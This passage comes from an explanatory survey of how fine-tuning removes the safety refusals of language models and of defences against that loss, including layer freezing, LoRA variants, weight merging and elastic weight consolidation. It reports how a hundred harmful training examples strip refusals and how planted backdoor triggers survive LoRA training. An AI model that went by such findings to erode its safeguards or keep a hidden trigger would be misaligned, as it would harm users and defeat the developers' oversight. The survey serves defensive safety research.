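Freezing did not improve the first score. Refusals fell to 3% or less on every model, about as low as without freezing. Freezing did improve the second score on every model, though very little on Llama. As a control, the team froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network. This produced almost none of the improvement, so the position of the frozen layers matters, not only their number.

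The two scores differ because many answers from the partly frozen models neither refused nor helped. Without freezing, 7% of answers contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe, and with freezing this rose to 30%. Two thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked to teach people to harass others online, the Llama model answered that "it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online". This isn't the form of refusal the model originally learned, but it doesn't help anyone harass others. Llama-Guard detected this partial protection, which a count of refusal phrases alone would have missed, but the count was needed to show how thoroughly the original behaviour had disappeared.

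The team also froze the published SPPFT bands in the four models for which they exist and fully fine-tuned the remaining layers, as SPPFT does. All four models had refused more than 92% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, three refused at most 10% and Gemma refused between 12% and 19%. The published band did not do clearly better than an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four models. This undermines the explanation that SPPFT works by locking refusals in place. It doesn't overturn SPPFT's results on ordinary instruction data, since an attacker, rather than a firm, would train on harmful examples alone.

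### Finding a behaviour is not the same as guarding it

Freezing seems reasonable because, if the aligned model's state at layer 15 is enough to restore refusals, keeping that state intact should preserve them.

Lee and colleagues' experiment is an unusually clean test of this because freezing the first 18 layers of Llama leaves them unchanged. Given the same text, those layers produce exactly the same state as in the aligned model, with whatever information about harm it carries. The refusals disappeared anyway, because fine-tuning had trained the 14 layers above to produce a different answer from that state.

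No one could have predicted this from the copying experiment, because its results describe only one damaged model. When all the layers were free to change, training did the decisive damage by layer 15, and the changes above that layer were not enough on their own to eliminate refusals. When the lower layers were frozen, the upper ones changed differently, and recovery required copying the aligned state at layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, the recovery point was also two to nine layers above the frozen ones. Lee and colleagues checked the Llama result in reverse by copying states from the partly frozen model into the aligned one. Doing this at layer 28 eliminated refusals, whereas copying states from a model trained on harmless data left the refusal rate at 78% to 85%.

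Freezing only a middle band of layers, as SPPFT does, has a further weakness because the layers below the band can still change. The frozen layers may then receive different inputs from the ones they were trained on.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing everything except the last layer, but refusals still fell to 13% or less on four of the six models. Refusals stayed much higher on the OLMo models, at 66% to 73% for the smaller one and 90% to 96% for the larger, and nobody has yet explained why. For most of the models, no practical amount of freezing would have preserved refusals against 100 harmful examples. A model with only one trainable layer may also not learn much of its new task.

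The same experiments help test whether fine-tuning destroys a model's recognition of harm or merely overrides it. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the aligned model's hidden states to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. Given one prompt of each kind, it still ranked the harmful one higher between 75% and 99.5% of the time, which supports Guo and colleagues' view that the signal survives. However, classifiers trained on three base models without alignment training scored 91% to 94%, close to the 95% to 98% for the aligned versions. Most of the surviving signal therefore seems to come from pretraining. Finding it in a fine-tuned model is poor evidence that the alignment training survived, and protecting it mostly preserves what the model had learned before that training.

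### Where freezing does help

Freezing works much better when there are only a few harmful examples, which is closer to the firm's situation. With five harmful examples and no freezing, Llama's refusal rate fell to 5% or less. With the first 18 layers frozen, it stayed between 91% and 96%, the same as before training. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. After 25 harmful examples, OLMo-2-7B kept 95% to 98% of its refusals, while Tulu and Qwen kept roughly 20% to 60%.

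Lee and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into harmless instruction data, with 100 training examples in total. They did this only for Llama:

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, first 18 layers frozen | Refusals, last 18 layers frozen | Unsafe answers, first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 42–66% |
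| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 64–86% |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most refusals and only slightly reduced performance on the new task. Average loss per token on held-out examples fell from 1.94 to 1.44–1.53 with nothing frozen, and to 1.52–1.56 with the first 18 layers frozen. At the midpoints of these ranges, the partly frozen model achieved almost nine tenths of the unfrozen model's improvement. It also did not become more prone to over-refusal. Freezing the last 18 layers instead gave the best result on the new task (1.35–1.37) but almost no protection, so the layers worth freezing for safety were also the more useful ones to train for the new task.

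Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data accidentally includes a few percent harmful examples. That may not hold for a customer with more data, since five percent of 100 examples is five bad examples, but five percent of 3,000 is 150. Every mixed dataset had the same size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number. The other runs suggest that the share isn't the deciding factor. Llama's refusals survived training on ten harmful examples and no harmless ones, a share of 100%, but did not survive 15 harmful examples out of 100. The likeliest explanations are that the number of harmful examples matters, or that the total amount of training does, since the mixed runs made about eight times as many updates as the run on ten examples. Under either explanation, freezing would probably give less protection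 to a firm with thousands of question-and-answer pairs.

For a firm whose data is entirely harmless, the evidence is more limited and mixed. All of Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments included harmful examples. SPPFT did well when models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, while Wei and colleagues' freeze failed after fine-tuning on 100 of them, but SPPFT froze whole layers and Wei and colleagues froze scattered weights. Freezing the early layers has so little downside that it is reasonable to try, provided the firm tests the finished model's refusals and compares them with those of a model trained without freezing.

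## Do low-rank adapters forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA freezes every weight of the aligned checkpoint, not just some layers, and trains a small addition alongside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

W' = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a scaling factor that the user sets. We call r the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old model.

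A low-rank adapter can change a model's behaviour even though the original weights stay frozen. For an input x, the layer adds the adapter's output to Wx, the output of the frozen weights, and later layers receive only the sum. A rank-8 adapter can change that sum in at most eight directions, but it does so for any input that its first matrix, A, responds to, including harmful requests that were nowhere in the training data. An adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can cover more than 200 matrices, so it has many places to disturb a refusal. *SaLoRA* (2025) gives a more formal reason. If harmless prompts also activate the weights that respond most to harmful ones, the training gradient has a component along those weights, and the adapter will disturb what they do.

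Since the original weights W never change, removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but it also removes the new skill. A firm could load the adapter only for questions about its own contracts. It would then need a way to identify those questions, and a harmful request worded as a contract question would still reach the fine-tuned model.

### Less forgetting, or just less learning?

The best-known comparison is dated because it used Llama-2-7B. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained that model on code and on mathematics, and measured what it retained by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and the rank-256 LoRA model 0.617. But the LoRA model had also learned less, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared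 with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, which had reached 21.8% after only four billion tokens.

In mathematics, LoRA had almost no advantage in retention. The rank-256 model had a retention score of 0.616, compared with 0.613 for the fully fine-tuned model. LoRA's best score on school maths problems was also lower, at 20.3% compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning.

Those runs used raw text, but the team also trained on questions and answers, which is closer to what our firm would do. With programming questions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the new skill (49.8% and 49.7%) and forgot less. With maths questions, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so a user can adjust the rank to balance the two.

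Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less. It is more interesting to compare models that have learned the same amount, and a later result of this kind is discouraging. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new knowledge to Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using settings at which the two methods learned almost equally well. LoRA lost 20.1% of the MMLU questions that the model had previously answered correctly, and full fine-tuning lost 21.4%. On medical exam questions, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning, 50.4% against 46.5%.

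*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on several tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning but only 0.6% with LoRA. The LoRA model still finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, because it had learned less to begin with.

None of these experiments measured refusals, and LoRA's effect on those depends heavily on the data. In Guo and colleagues' Llama model, LoRA preserved most of the refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed when trained on 100 harmless examples, but it did much worse with 5,000. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When all the training examples are harmful, LoRA makes no useful difference.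 *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing about 95% of harmful requests with either method. LoRA seems to slow the loss of refusals when the data is mild, but a long enough run can still cause it.

### Adapters also keep bad behaviour

If LoRA preserves earlier behaviour because it changes the model little, it should preserve unwanted behaviour too. Luong and Chen (2026) tested this in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. They took models deliberately trained to misclassify any text containing a hidden trigger, fine-tuned them on clean data, and checked whether the trigger still worked.

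With LoRA, it still worked at least 84% of the time in all 18 tests, and more than 99% of the time in 14 of them. Full fine-tuning lowered the rate more, but not reliably. It brought the rate below 50% in eight tests. The models were BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model) and a Llama model, and the tasks were simple classification, so the exact rates may not carry over to a modern chat model.

The usual explanation for this is LoRA's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the size of the update matters more. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input, and for the adapter this was far smaller than for the original weights. Their theorem gives a threshold for the factor s by which one would have to multiply the adapter before the clean answer wins:

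s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_W / σ_BA)

The two σ's are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the adapter. ρ_bd measures the strength of the planted association, and ρ_eff measures how much more the adapter supports the clean answer than it responds to the trigger. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished adapter, the planted behaviour persisted at first and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts. Very large factors also reduced accuracy on clean text.

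A planted trigger survives LoRA well, even though refusals often don't. The trigger likely survives because clean training data never contains it, and these models were already fairly good at the new task, so training had little reason to change the relevant weights. Ordinary instruction data, by contrast, constantly trains a model to start answering straight away, which is the opposite of refusing. Whether LoRA retains a behaviour therefore depends on whether the new data trains against it, not on whether the behaviour is worth keeping. A firm that downloads a flawed model shouldn't expect a LoRA run on clean data to fix it.

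### Penalising changes to the adapter

Plain LoRA has no term in its loss for old behaviour. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add one. Their method, LaLoRA, minimises

L_task + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i is an adapter weight, θ_i⁰ its starting value, and F_i its Fisher information, estimated on examples of old skills. This is elastic weight consolidation applied only to the adapter, which makes it cheap. It needs proxy data, but very little: one batch from each of three public reasoning datasets.

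The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems, with a strict and a mild setting of λ. For comparison they also tried a penalty that treats every adapter weight as equally important, which needs no proxy data at all:

| Method | Old skills | New maths skill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, strict | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, mild | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, strict | 65.7% | 18.4% |
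| Equal penalty, mild | 63.3% | 24.8% |

LaLoRA's strict setting preserved four points of old skill, with a loss in maths well within the variation between runs. At the mild setting, the Fisher information gave practically no advantage over the equal penalty. The test also favours the method, because the three datasets that supplied the proxy data were also used to measure forgetting. However, using just one of them as proxy data helped on the other two, so the benefit doesn't come only from this overlap. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish these importance estimates alongside their weights, so that customers wouldn't have to look for proxy data.

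LaLoRA's experiments cover general skills in a base model. Several other methods try to preserve refusals, and most are based on the idea that changing the weights in some directions is safer than in others.

### Trimming the update toward the aligned model

Safe LoRA, the method of Hsu and colleagues, edits the adapter after training and uses no data. It compares the aligned chat model with the base model from before alignment. For each adapted matrix, the procedure is:

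1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V, the change made by alignment.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, and multiply the update by it to get C·BA.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between C·BA and BA. If it falls below a chosen threshold, replace BA with C·BA.

The reasoning is that an update pointing away from V is most likely to damage alignment. C is a substitute for an exact projection, which took about 250 times as long to compute.

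When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries, the threshold selected seven of the 64 adapted matrices. Trimming them lowered the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 9.7% to 3.9%, and the summaries were no worse. With 100 harmful examples in the mix, trimming lowered that share from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3 lost little safety when trained on harmless data, so trimming barely improved safety and lowered the task score by 1.4 points. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that a low threshold trims fewer layers, which protects the new task but limits the improvement in safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one, keeping the part of the update that lies inside the estimated safe directions and weakening the rest.

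Safe LoRA may owe its effect more to shrinking the adapter's update than to changing its direction. For a square matrix, the average factor by which C scales a direction equals the typical (root-mean-square) change that alignment made to a single weight. That number is far below 1, so C shrinks most of the update to almost nothing. One of Hsu and colleagues' results fits this reading, because deleting the adapter would have produced much the same numbers. After training on harmful examples alone, they trimmed every adapted matrix, and Llama-2's rate of unrefused requests returned to exactly its original 3.03%, with a chat-quality score of 6.34 against 6.31 before any training.

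Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training. They add a penalty to the loss:

L_task + λ · ‖(I − C)·ΔW‖²

ΔW is the update and C is now the exact projection onto V's directions, so (I − C)·ΔW is the part of the update outside them. The motivation is an experiment that pushed Llama-2's weights along different directions. The model stayed safe over a long distance along V, but quickly became unsafe in the direction that harmful training takes. The paper calls the region where the model stays safe a narrow safety basin. On a news classification task with 10% harmful examples, the penalty cut the harmful-response rate from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. With clean data, the rate was already low at 2.4% and fell to 1.6%.

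Both methods need the unaligned base model. V also contains everything else the model learned in post-training, such as following instructions and writing in a chatty style, so neither method can isolate refusals.

### Leaving harmful prompts untouched

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, don't need the base model, because they work from the model's inputs. Their method, GuardSpace, feeds about 500 harmful prompts to the aligned model and records X, the hidden states that enter each adapted layer. It then finds the directions that X does not use and builds a matrix P that projects onto them, so that PX = 0. The adapter becomes BAP instead of BA, which means that

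(W + BAP)X = WX

whatever values A and B take during training. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of W that matter least for those prompts, rather than from zero.

Since the equation holds in every adapted layer, the whole network should process these prompts exactly as it did before. Lee and colleagues could not achieve this by freezing the early layers, because the later layers learned to respond differently to the same hidden state. The guarantee covers only the sampled prompts, and protection for other prompts depends on how closely they resemble those. The trained model still answered 24.8% of harmful test requests with 120 sampled prompts, but about 5% or fewer with 220 or more. More varied prompts would presumably protect against a wider range of requests, but they also leave fewer directions for learning the new task.

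Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths mixed with different shares of harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 4.4% of harmful requests and solved 13.0% of the maths problems.

| Harmful examples | Harmful-response rate: LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Maths score: LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
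| 5% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.8% | 24.4% |

The projector provides nearly all of GuardSpace's protection. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, removing the projector raised the harmful-response rate from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. However, the projector lowered accuracy on the news task from 91.7% to 85.6%. GuardSpace also protected newer models, though less completely. With the same 10% contamination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 12.0% of harmful requests after GuardSpace training, compared with 74.0% after plain LoRA and 9.6% before fine-tuning.

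A test of SaLoRA suggests that not every constraint of this type works so well. SaLoRA keeps the adapter's effect orthogonal to the hidden features that the model uses for harmful prompts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that, with SaLoRA, 99% of harmful requests were refused after fine-tuning on harmless data. But when 5% of the examples were harmful, the Llama model still answered 84% of harmful requests and a Qwen model 88%, compared with 94% to 96% for plain LoRA. The original Llama model refused only 82% of harmful requests, so a 99% refusal rate is also a failure to preserve its behaviour, and the fine-tuned model may well be refusing harmless questions too.

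### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest remedy makes no attempt to find safe directions. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune as usual and then take a weighted average of the old and new weights:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_old + λ·θ_new

With LoRA, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights amounts to scaling down the adapter. Both models share the original weights W, so if BA is the full update, the average is W + λBA. Setting λ to 0 removes the adapter, setting it to 1 keeps it whole, and a firm can try any value in between without retraining. The method needs neither safety data nor the base model.

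The team chose λ by performance on the new task alone, using held-out examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally answered 1.2% of the harmful requests in one test set, the results were:

| New task | Harmful-response rate, fine-tuned | Merged | Task score, original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 6.4% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
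| Programming | 11.7% | 4.3% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Calling software tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 |

On a second, easier set of harmful requests, the medical model's rate fell from 30.06% to 0.32%. Merging also brought Llama's instruction following nearly back to its original level, so it is one of the few methods here with evidence beyond refusals and general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved less, with its rate falling from 17.9% to 12.3% after the reasoning task but rising slightly, from 8.1% to 9.4%, after the tool task.

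A rough calculation shows how a smaller update can keep most of a new skill while avoiding most of the damage to old behaviour. Suppose the loss on the new task is quadratic with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights, and the damage is quadratic with its minimum at the old weights. Moving a fraction λ of the way from the old weights to the fine-tuned ones then gives 2λ − λ² of the improvement and λ² of the damage. Moving halfway gives 75% of the improvement and 25% of the damage. Real models don't follow these formulas exactly, but the first step away from the old weights is generally the most useful and the least harmful.

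Farn and colleagues tested only harmless data, so their results don't show whether merging helps when the fine-tuning data is contaminated. Choosing λ by task performance can also result in an unsafe model. When they did this with a different averaging formula for the medical task, they got a model that answered 24.3% of harmful requests. A firm that tries merging should also test refusals at each value of λ, which requires only some harmful prompts.

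### Does safety have directions of its own?

Safe LoRA and AsFT both assume that the change made by alignment identifies directions specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They took the strongest alignment directions in V and kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along them. This gave no protection against harmful training, which tended to work better through these directions than through random ones, as did maths training. If the directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have lost its effect. The differences were sometimes small. When they kept three quarters of the directions in a small Qwen model, its harmfulness grade after harmful training was 1.90 out of 5 with V's strongest directions, 1.92 with a random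 choice of V's directions, and 1.83 with directions from a random matrix.

Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful and removed the part of the update along V's strongest directions. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. When they compared the main directions of different updates, maths training and harmful training overlapped the most, more than harmful training and alignment did. They conclude that constraining updates with V "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature".

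A simpler objection to AsFT's penalty is that a projection ignores sign. The update −V, which would turn the aligned model back into the base model, lies entirely within V's directions and so incurs no penalty. Yang and colleagues' safety basin shows that a model can safely move some distance along V, but their penalty doesn't penalize a much larger set of movements, including some that undo alignment.

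*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers a partial counterexample. When developers use LoRA for safety training, the resulting change barely overlaps with the model's main directions (similarity is typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning). Safety may therefore be separable if developers train it with LoRA from the start. This does little for a customer whose model learned its refusals through full fine-tuning. The paper also measures overlap with the model's existing weights rather than with the changes a later task will make.

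Most of the measured results hold despite Ponkshe and colleagues' objection, even where the explanation for them fails. Merging and LaLoRA never relied on safety directions. GuardSpace relies on a weaker assumption, that harmful prompts leave enough directions unused for the new task. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping directions, which may be why GuardSpace lost accuracy on the news task, but even if the strongest directions overlap, the weak ones may still leave room. Safe LoRA and AsFT did reduce harmful responses, and on Llama-2 they sacrificed little of the new skill. But merging achieves the same thing without assuming anything about directions, so Safe LoRA and AsFT may work mainly by making the update smaller.

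Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues include plain shrinking among their main comparisons, though that comparison would settle the question. A firm with a finished adapter can run it by trying several values of λ and measuring refusals and the new skill at each. If Safe LoRA does no better than the best of these, the firm has no reason to look for the base model.

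## Can elastic weight consolidation work without the old data?

Merging scales every part of an update by the same factor, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) sets a separate penalty for changing each weight. Fine-tuning can then freely change the weights that matter little for old behaviour, while the important ones stay close to their old values. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

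### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let A be the old data and B the new data. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, which a firm can compute from its own examples. The constant doesn't depend on the weights. All the information from the old data is therefore in p(θ | A), the old task's posterior, which describes how probable each setting of the weights was after the old training. A firm that had a formula for this posterior wouldn't need the old data.

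No usable formula exists for a large network, so EWC approximates the posterior in three steps:

1. Replace it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, −½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) plus a constant, where H describes how sharply the old loss curves upward around θ*. There is no linear term because the old training is assumed to have ended at a minimum, where the slope is zero.
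2. Replace H with the Fisher information matrix F. The two are equivalent near a minimum, but F needs only first derivatives and never gives a negative penalty.
3. Keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number per weight. The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

Reversing the signs turns this into a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

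The weight λ sets how much the old behaviour counts relative to the new task. Strict Bayesian reasoning would determine its value, but in practice people choose it by trial and error.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and the old training left both at zero. The old loss is ½(100a² + b²), so a is a hundred times as important as b, with Fisher values of 100 for a and 1 for b. The new loss is ½(a + b − 2)², which is zero whenever a + b = 2.

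| Method | a | b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.5 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.018 | 1.80 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.016 | 41.8 |
| Freezing a | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| EWC with the two importances swapped | 1.80 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 162 |

Plain training moves both weights equally because they affect the new task equally. EWC makes nearly all of the change in b, where it does little damage. The uniform penalty only stops training a little early, giving the same weights as a merge that keeps 91% of the update. Freezing a does almost as well as EWC here because a is so much more important than b. EWC should have more of an advantage when importance varies gradually across weights, with no obvious cutoff for which ones to freeze.

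With the importances swapped, EWC makes nearly all of the change in the weight that matters most, and the old loss is more than three times as high as with no protection. But the estimates don't have to be accurate, because a roughly correct ranking gives most of the benefit. If a's estimated importance were ten times b's, instead of a hundred times, the old loss would be 2.7 at the same new loss.

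EWC stores no old examples during fine-tuning, but it needs data to compute how important each weight is, and using the wrong data can do harm. If a firm measures importance on exam questions, a weight that matters for refusals but not for exams will get a low importance value. The penalties on changing other weights may then cause fine-tuning to change this weight more than it would without EWC.

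### What the estimate requires

The Fisher value for weight i is

F_i = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

where x is a prompt from the old data, y is an answer sampled from the old model, and the derivative is taken at the old weights. To estimate it, one gives the model a prompt, samples an answer, computes how fast the log-probability of that answer changes with each weight, squares the results, and averages them over many prompts. The answers come from the model itself. A firm with the aligned checkpoint therefore lacks only the prompts.

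In practice, researchers compute the Fisher in several ways and rarely report which one they used. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks that a network learns one after another. Each accuracy is an average over 30 runs, with the best λ for that method:

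| How the Fisher is computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, weighted by the model's probability for it | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, on only 500 examples per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per example, sampled from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| The correct label from the dataset (the "empirical Fisher") | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Correct labels, with gradients summed over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
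| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

These differences are small compared with the benefit of using EWC at all. But the best value of λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so a value copied from one paper may be useless with another paper's code. To save time, Van de Ven recommends using fewer examples but still computing the Fisher exactly for each. This is hard with a language model because it requires a separate gradient for every possible next token at every position, so sampling from the model is more realistic.

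The empirical Fisher also has a weakness that matters for refusals. Suppose again that a model can only refuse or comply, and that it refuses a certain request 99% of the time. If the dataset's answer is the refusal, the squared gradient with respect to the model's score for refusing is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001. The exact calculation includes the 1% of cases in which the model complies:

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

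That is 99 times as large. The more firmly the developer has trained a refusal, the more the empirical Fisher underestimates its importance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this problem in image classifiers, and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces it to the size of the output gradient. Both propose corrections. Sampling answers from the model also corrects the estimate on average, but nearly all of the total comes from the one answer in a hundred that complies, and a small sample will usually not include that answer.

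### Exam questions as a stand-in

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) tried EWC with proxy data in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They wanted to improve the Lithuanian of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model without damaging its other abilities. They had no access to Google's training data, so they computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Then they trained all the weights on a tenth of the Lithuanian portion of CulturaX, a collection of web text, with six values of λ from zero to 10¹².

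Without EWC, the model's average accuracy dropped sharply, and training often didn't improve its Lithuanian scores. With EWC at suitable strengths, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of the seven Lithuanian versions. Maths is the most informative case, because the Lithuanian text contained little or none. The model lost its ability to solve school maths problems without EWC, but kept it when the penalty strength, λ, was above about a million. At 10¹², the penalty was so strong that the model hardly changed.

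So a public dataset can supply useful importance values for a model whose training data is secret. It is less clear how much those values helped preserve English, because the study didn't test a uniform penalty, which might also have worked by limiting how far the weights moved. One of the seven English benchmarks was MMLU, which also supplied the importance values. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they compared no rival methods and that using MMLU still needs a theoretical justification. They also started from a chat model but didn't test its refusals, which MMLU's exam questions would rarely elicit.

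A firm could choose prompts closer to the behaviour it wants to keep. Guo and colleagues used harmful prompts paired with refusals to estimate the sensitivity of refusals, and similar prompts are publicly available. They used the estimate to study damage, but it could be the F in an EWC penalty. Alssum and colleagues have adapted EWC to preserve safety alignment, treating it as the old task.

Importance values can also help a firm choose its training data. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a Fisher diagonal on a small proxy set and used it to score medical documents. The score depends on how each document's gradient is distributed across important and unimportant weights, and the method avoids selecting documents that repeat one another. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, training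 on a billion selected tokens gave better medical results and less forgetting than training on ten billion tokens with replay of general text. Selecting data is less useful to a firm with only a few thousand examples, because it needs to keep most of them.

### Importance values left over from training

The original developer may already have a usable estimate. Adam, the most common family of optimizers for training neural networks, keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and uses it to adjust the size of each step:

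v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

Here g is the weight's average gradient over the current batch. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used these stored values in place of the Fisher. The main difference is that Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, while the usual Fisher squares each example's gradient first.

For EWC, they tested the recycled values on three series of image tasks. On the hardest series, the network reached 75.3% accuracy with recycled values and 76.0% with an ordinary Fisher. They first had to multiply the recycled values by the number of examples used to compute the ordinary Fisher. Without that adjustment, accuracy fell to 61.5%, which again shows that the right λ depends on how the Fisher is calculated. Loading the stored values took less than a second, while computing the Fisher took about 21 minutes.

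These networks had at most 2.1 million weights, so the results may not carry over to a chat model. A more basic obstacle is access to the optimizer's values. Li, Dangel and colleagues point out that developers don't usually share them, and a customer can't recover them from the released weights.

Even if a developer shared Adam's running averages of squared gradients, they might not give customers what they need. At the usual setting of β = 0.999, these averages mostly reflect the last few thousand steps. For a chat model, those steps belong to the final stage of post-training, which may consist largely of maths and programming problems. Weights that matter mainly for refusals could then get low importance values. Developers would help customers more by computing and publishing a separate Fisher for each behaviour worth keeping.

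### Sampling from the model itself

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can supply the prompts as well as the answers. If x is a complete text sampled from the old model, the Fisher becomes

F_i = E_x [ (∂ log p_θ(x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

EWC needs no outside dataset if it uses the exact Fisher information for the model's own distribution over texts. This can be estimated with only the checkpoint, using text the model generates.

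Such samples are easy to get from a chat model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave a small Llama chat model only the marker that opens a text. The model produced passages that looked like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) did the same with two other models in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. Both teams trained directly on the samples and did not use them to compute the Fisher information, so neither tested how well EWC would work with such samples.

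Text the model generates without a prompt will rarely contain a dangerous request followed by a refusal, so weights that matter only for refusals would get low importance values. The firm would have to supply harmful prompts itself and let the model write the answers. It could do the same for other behaviour, but would need to decide how much each kind of prompt should count.

### What the diagonal ignores

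A diagonal Fisher ignores interactions between weights. In the earlier model with two weights, the old loss could be 50(a + b)² or 50(a − b)². Both have a second derivative of 100 with respect to each weight, so EWC gives them the same penalty. It estimates that moving both weights from 0 to 1 will raise the old loss by 100, but the move raises the first loss by 200 and leaves the second at zero. EWC therefore gives too little protection in the first case and penalizes a harmless change in the second.

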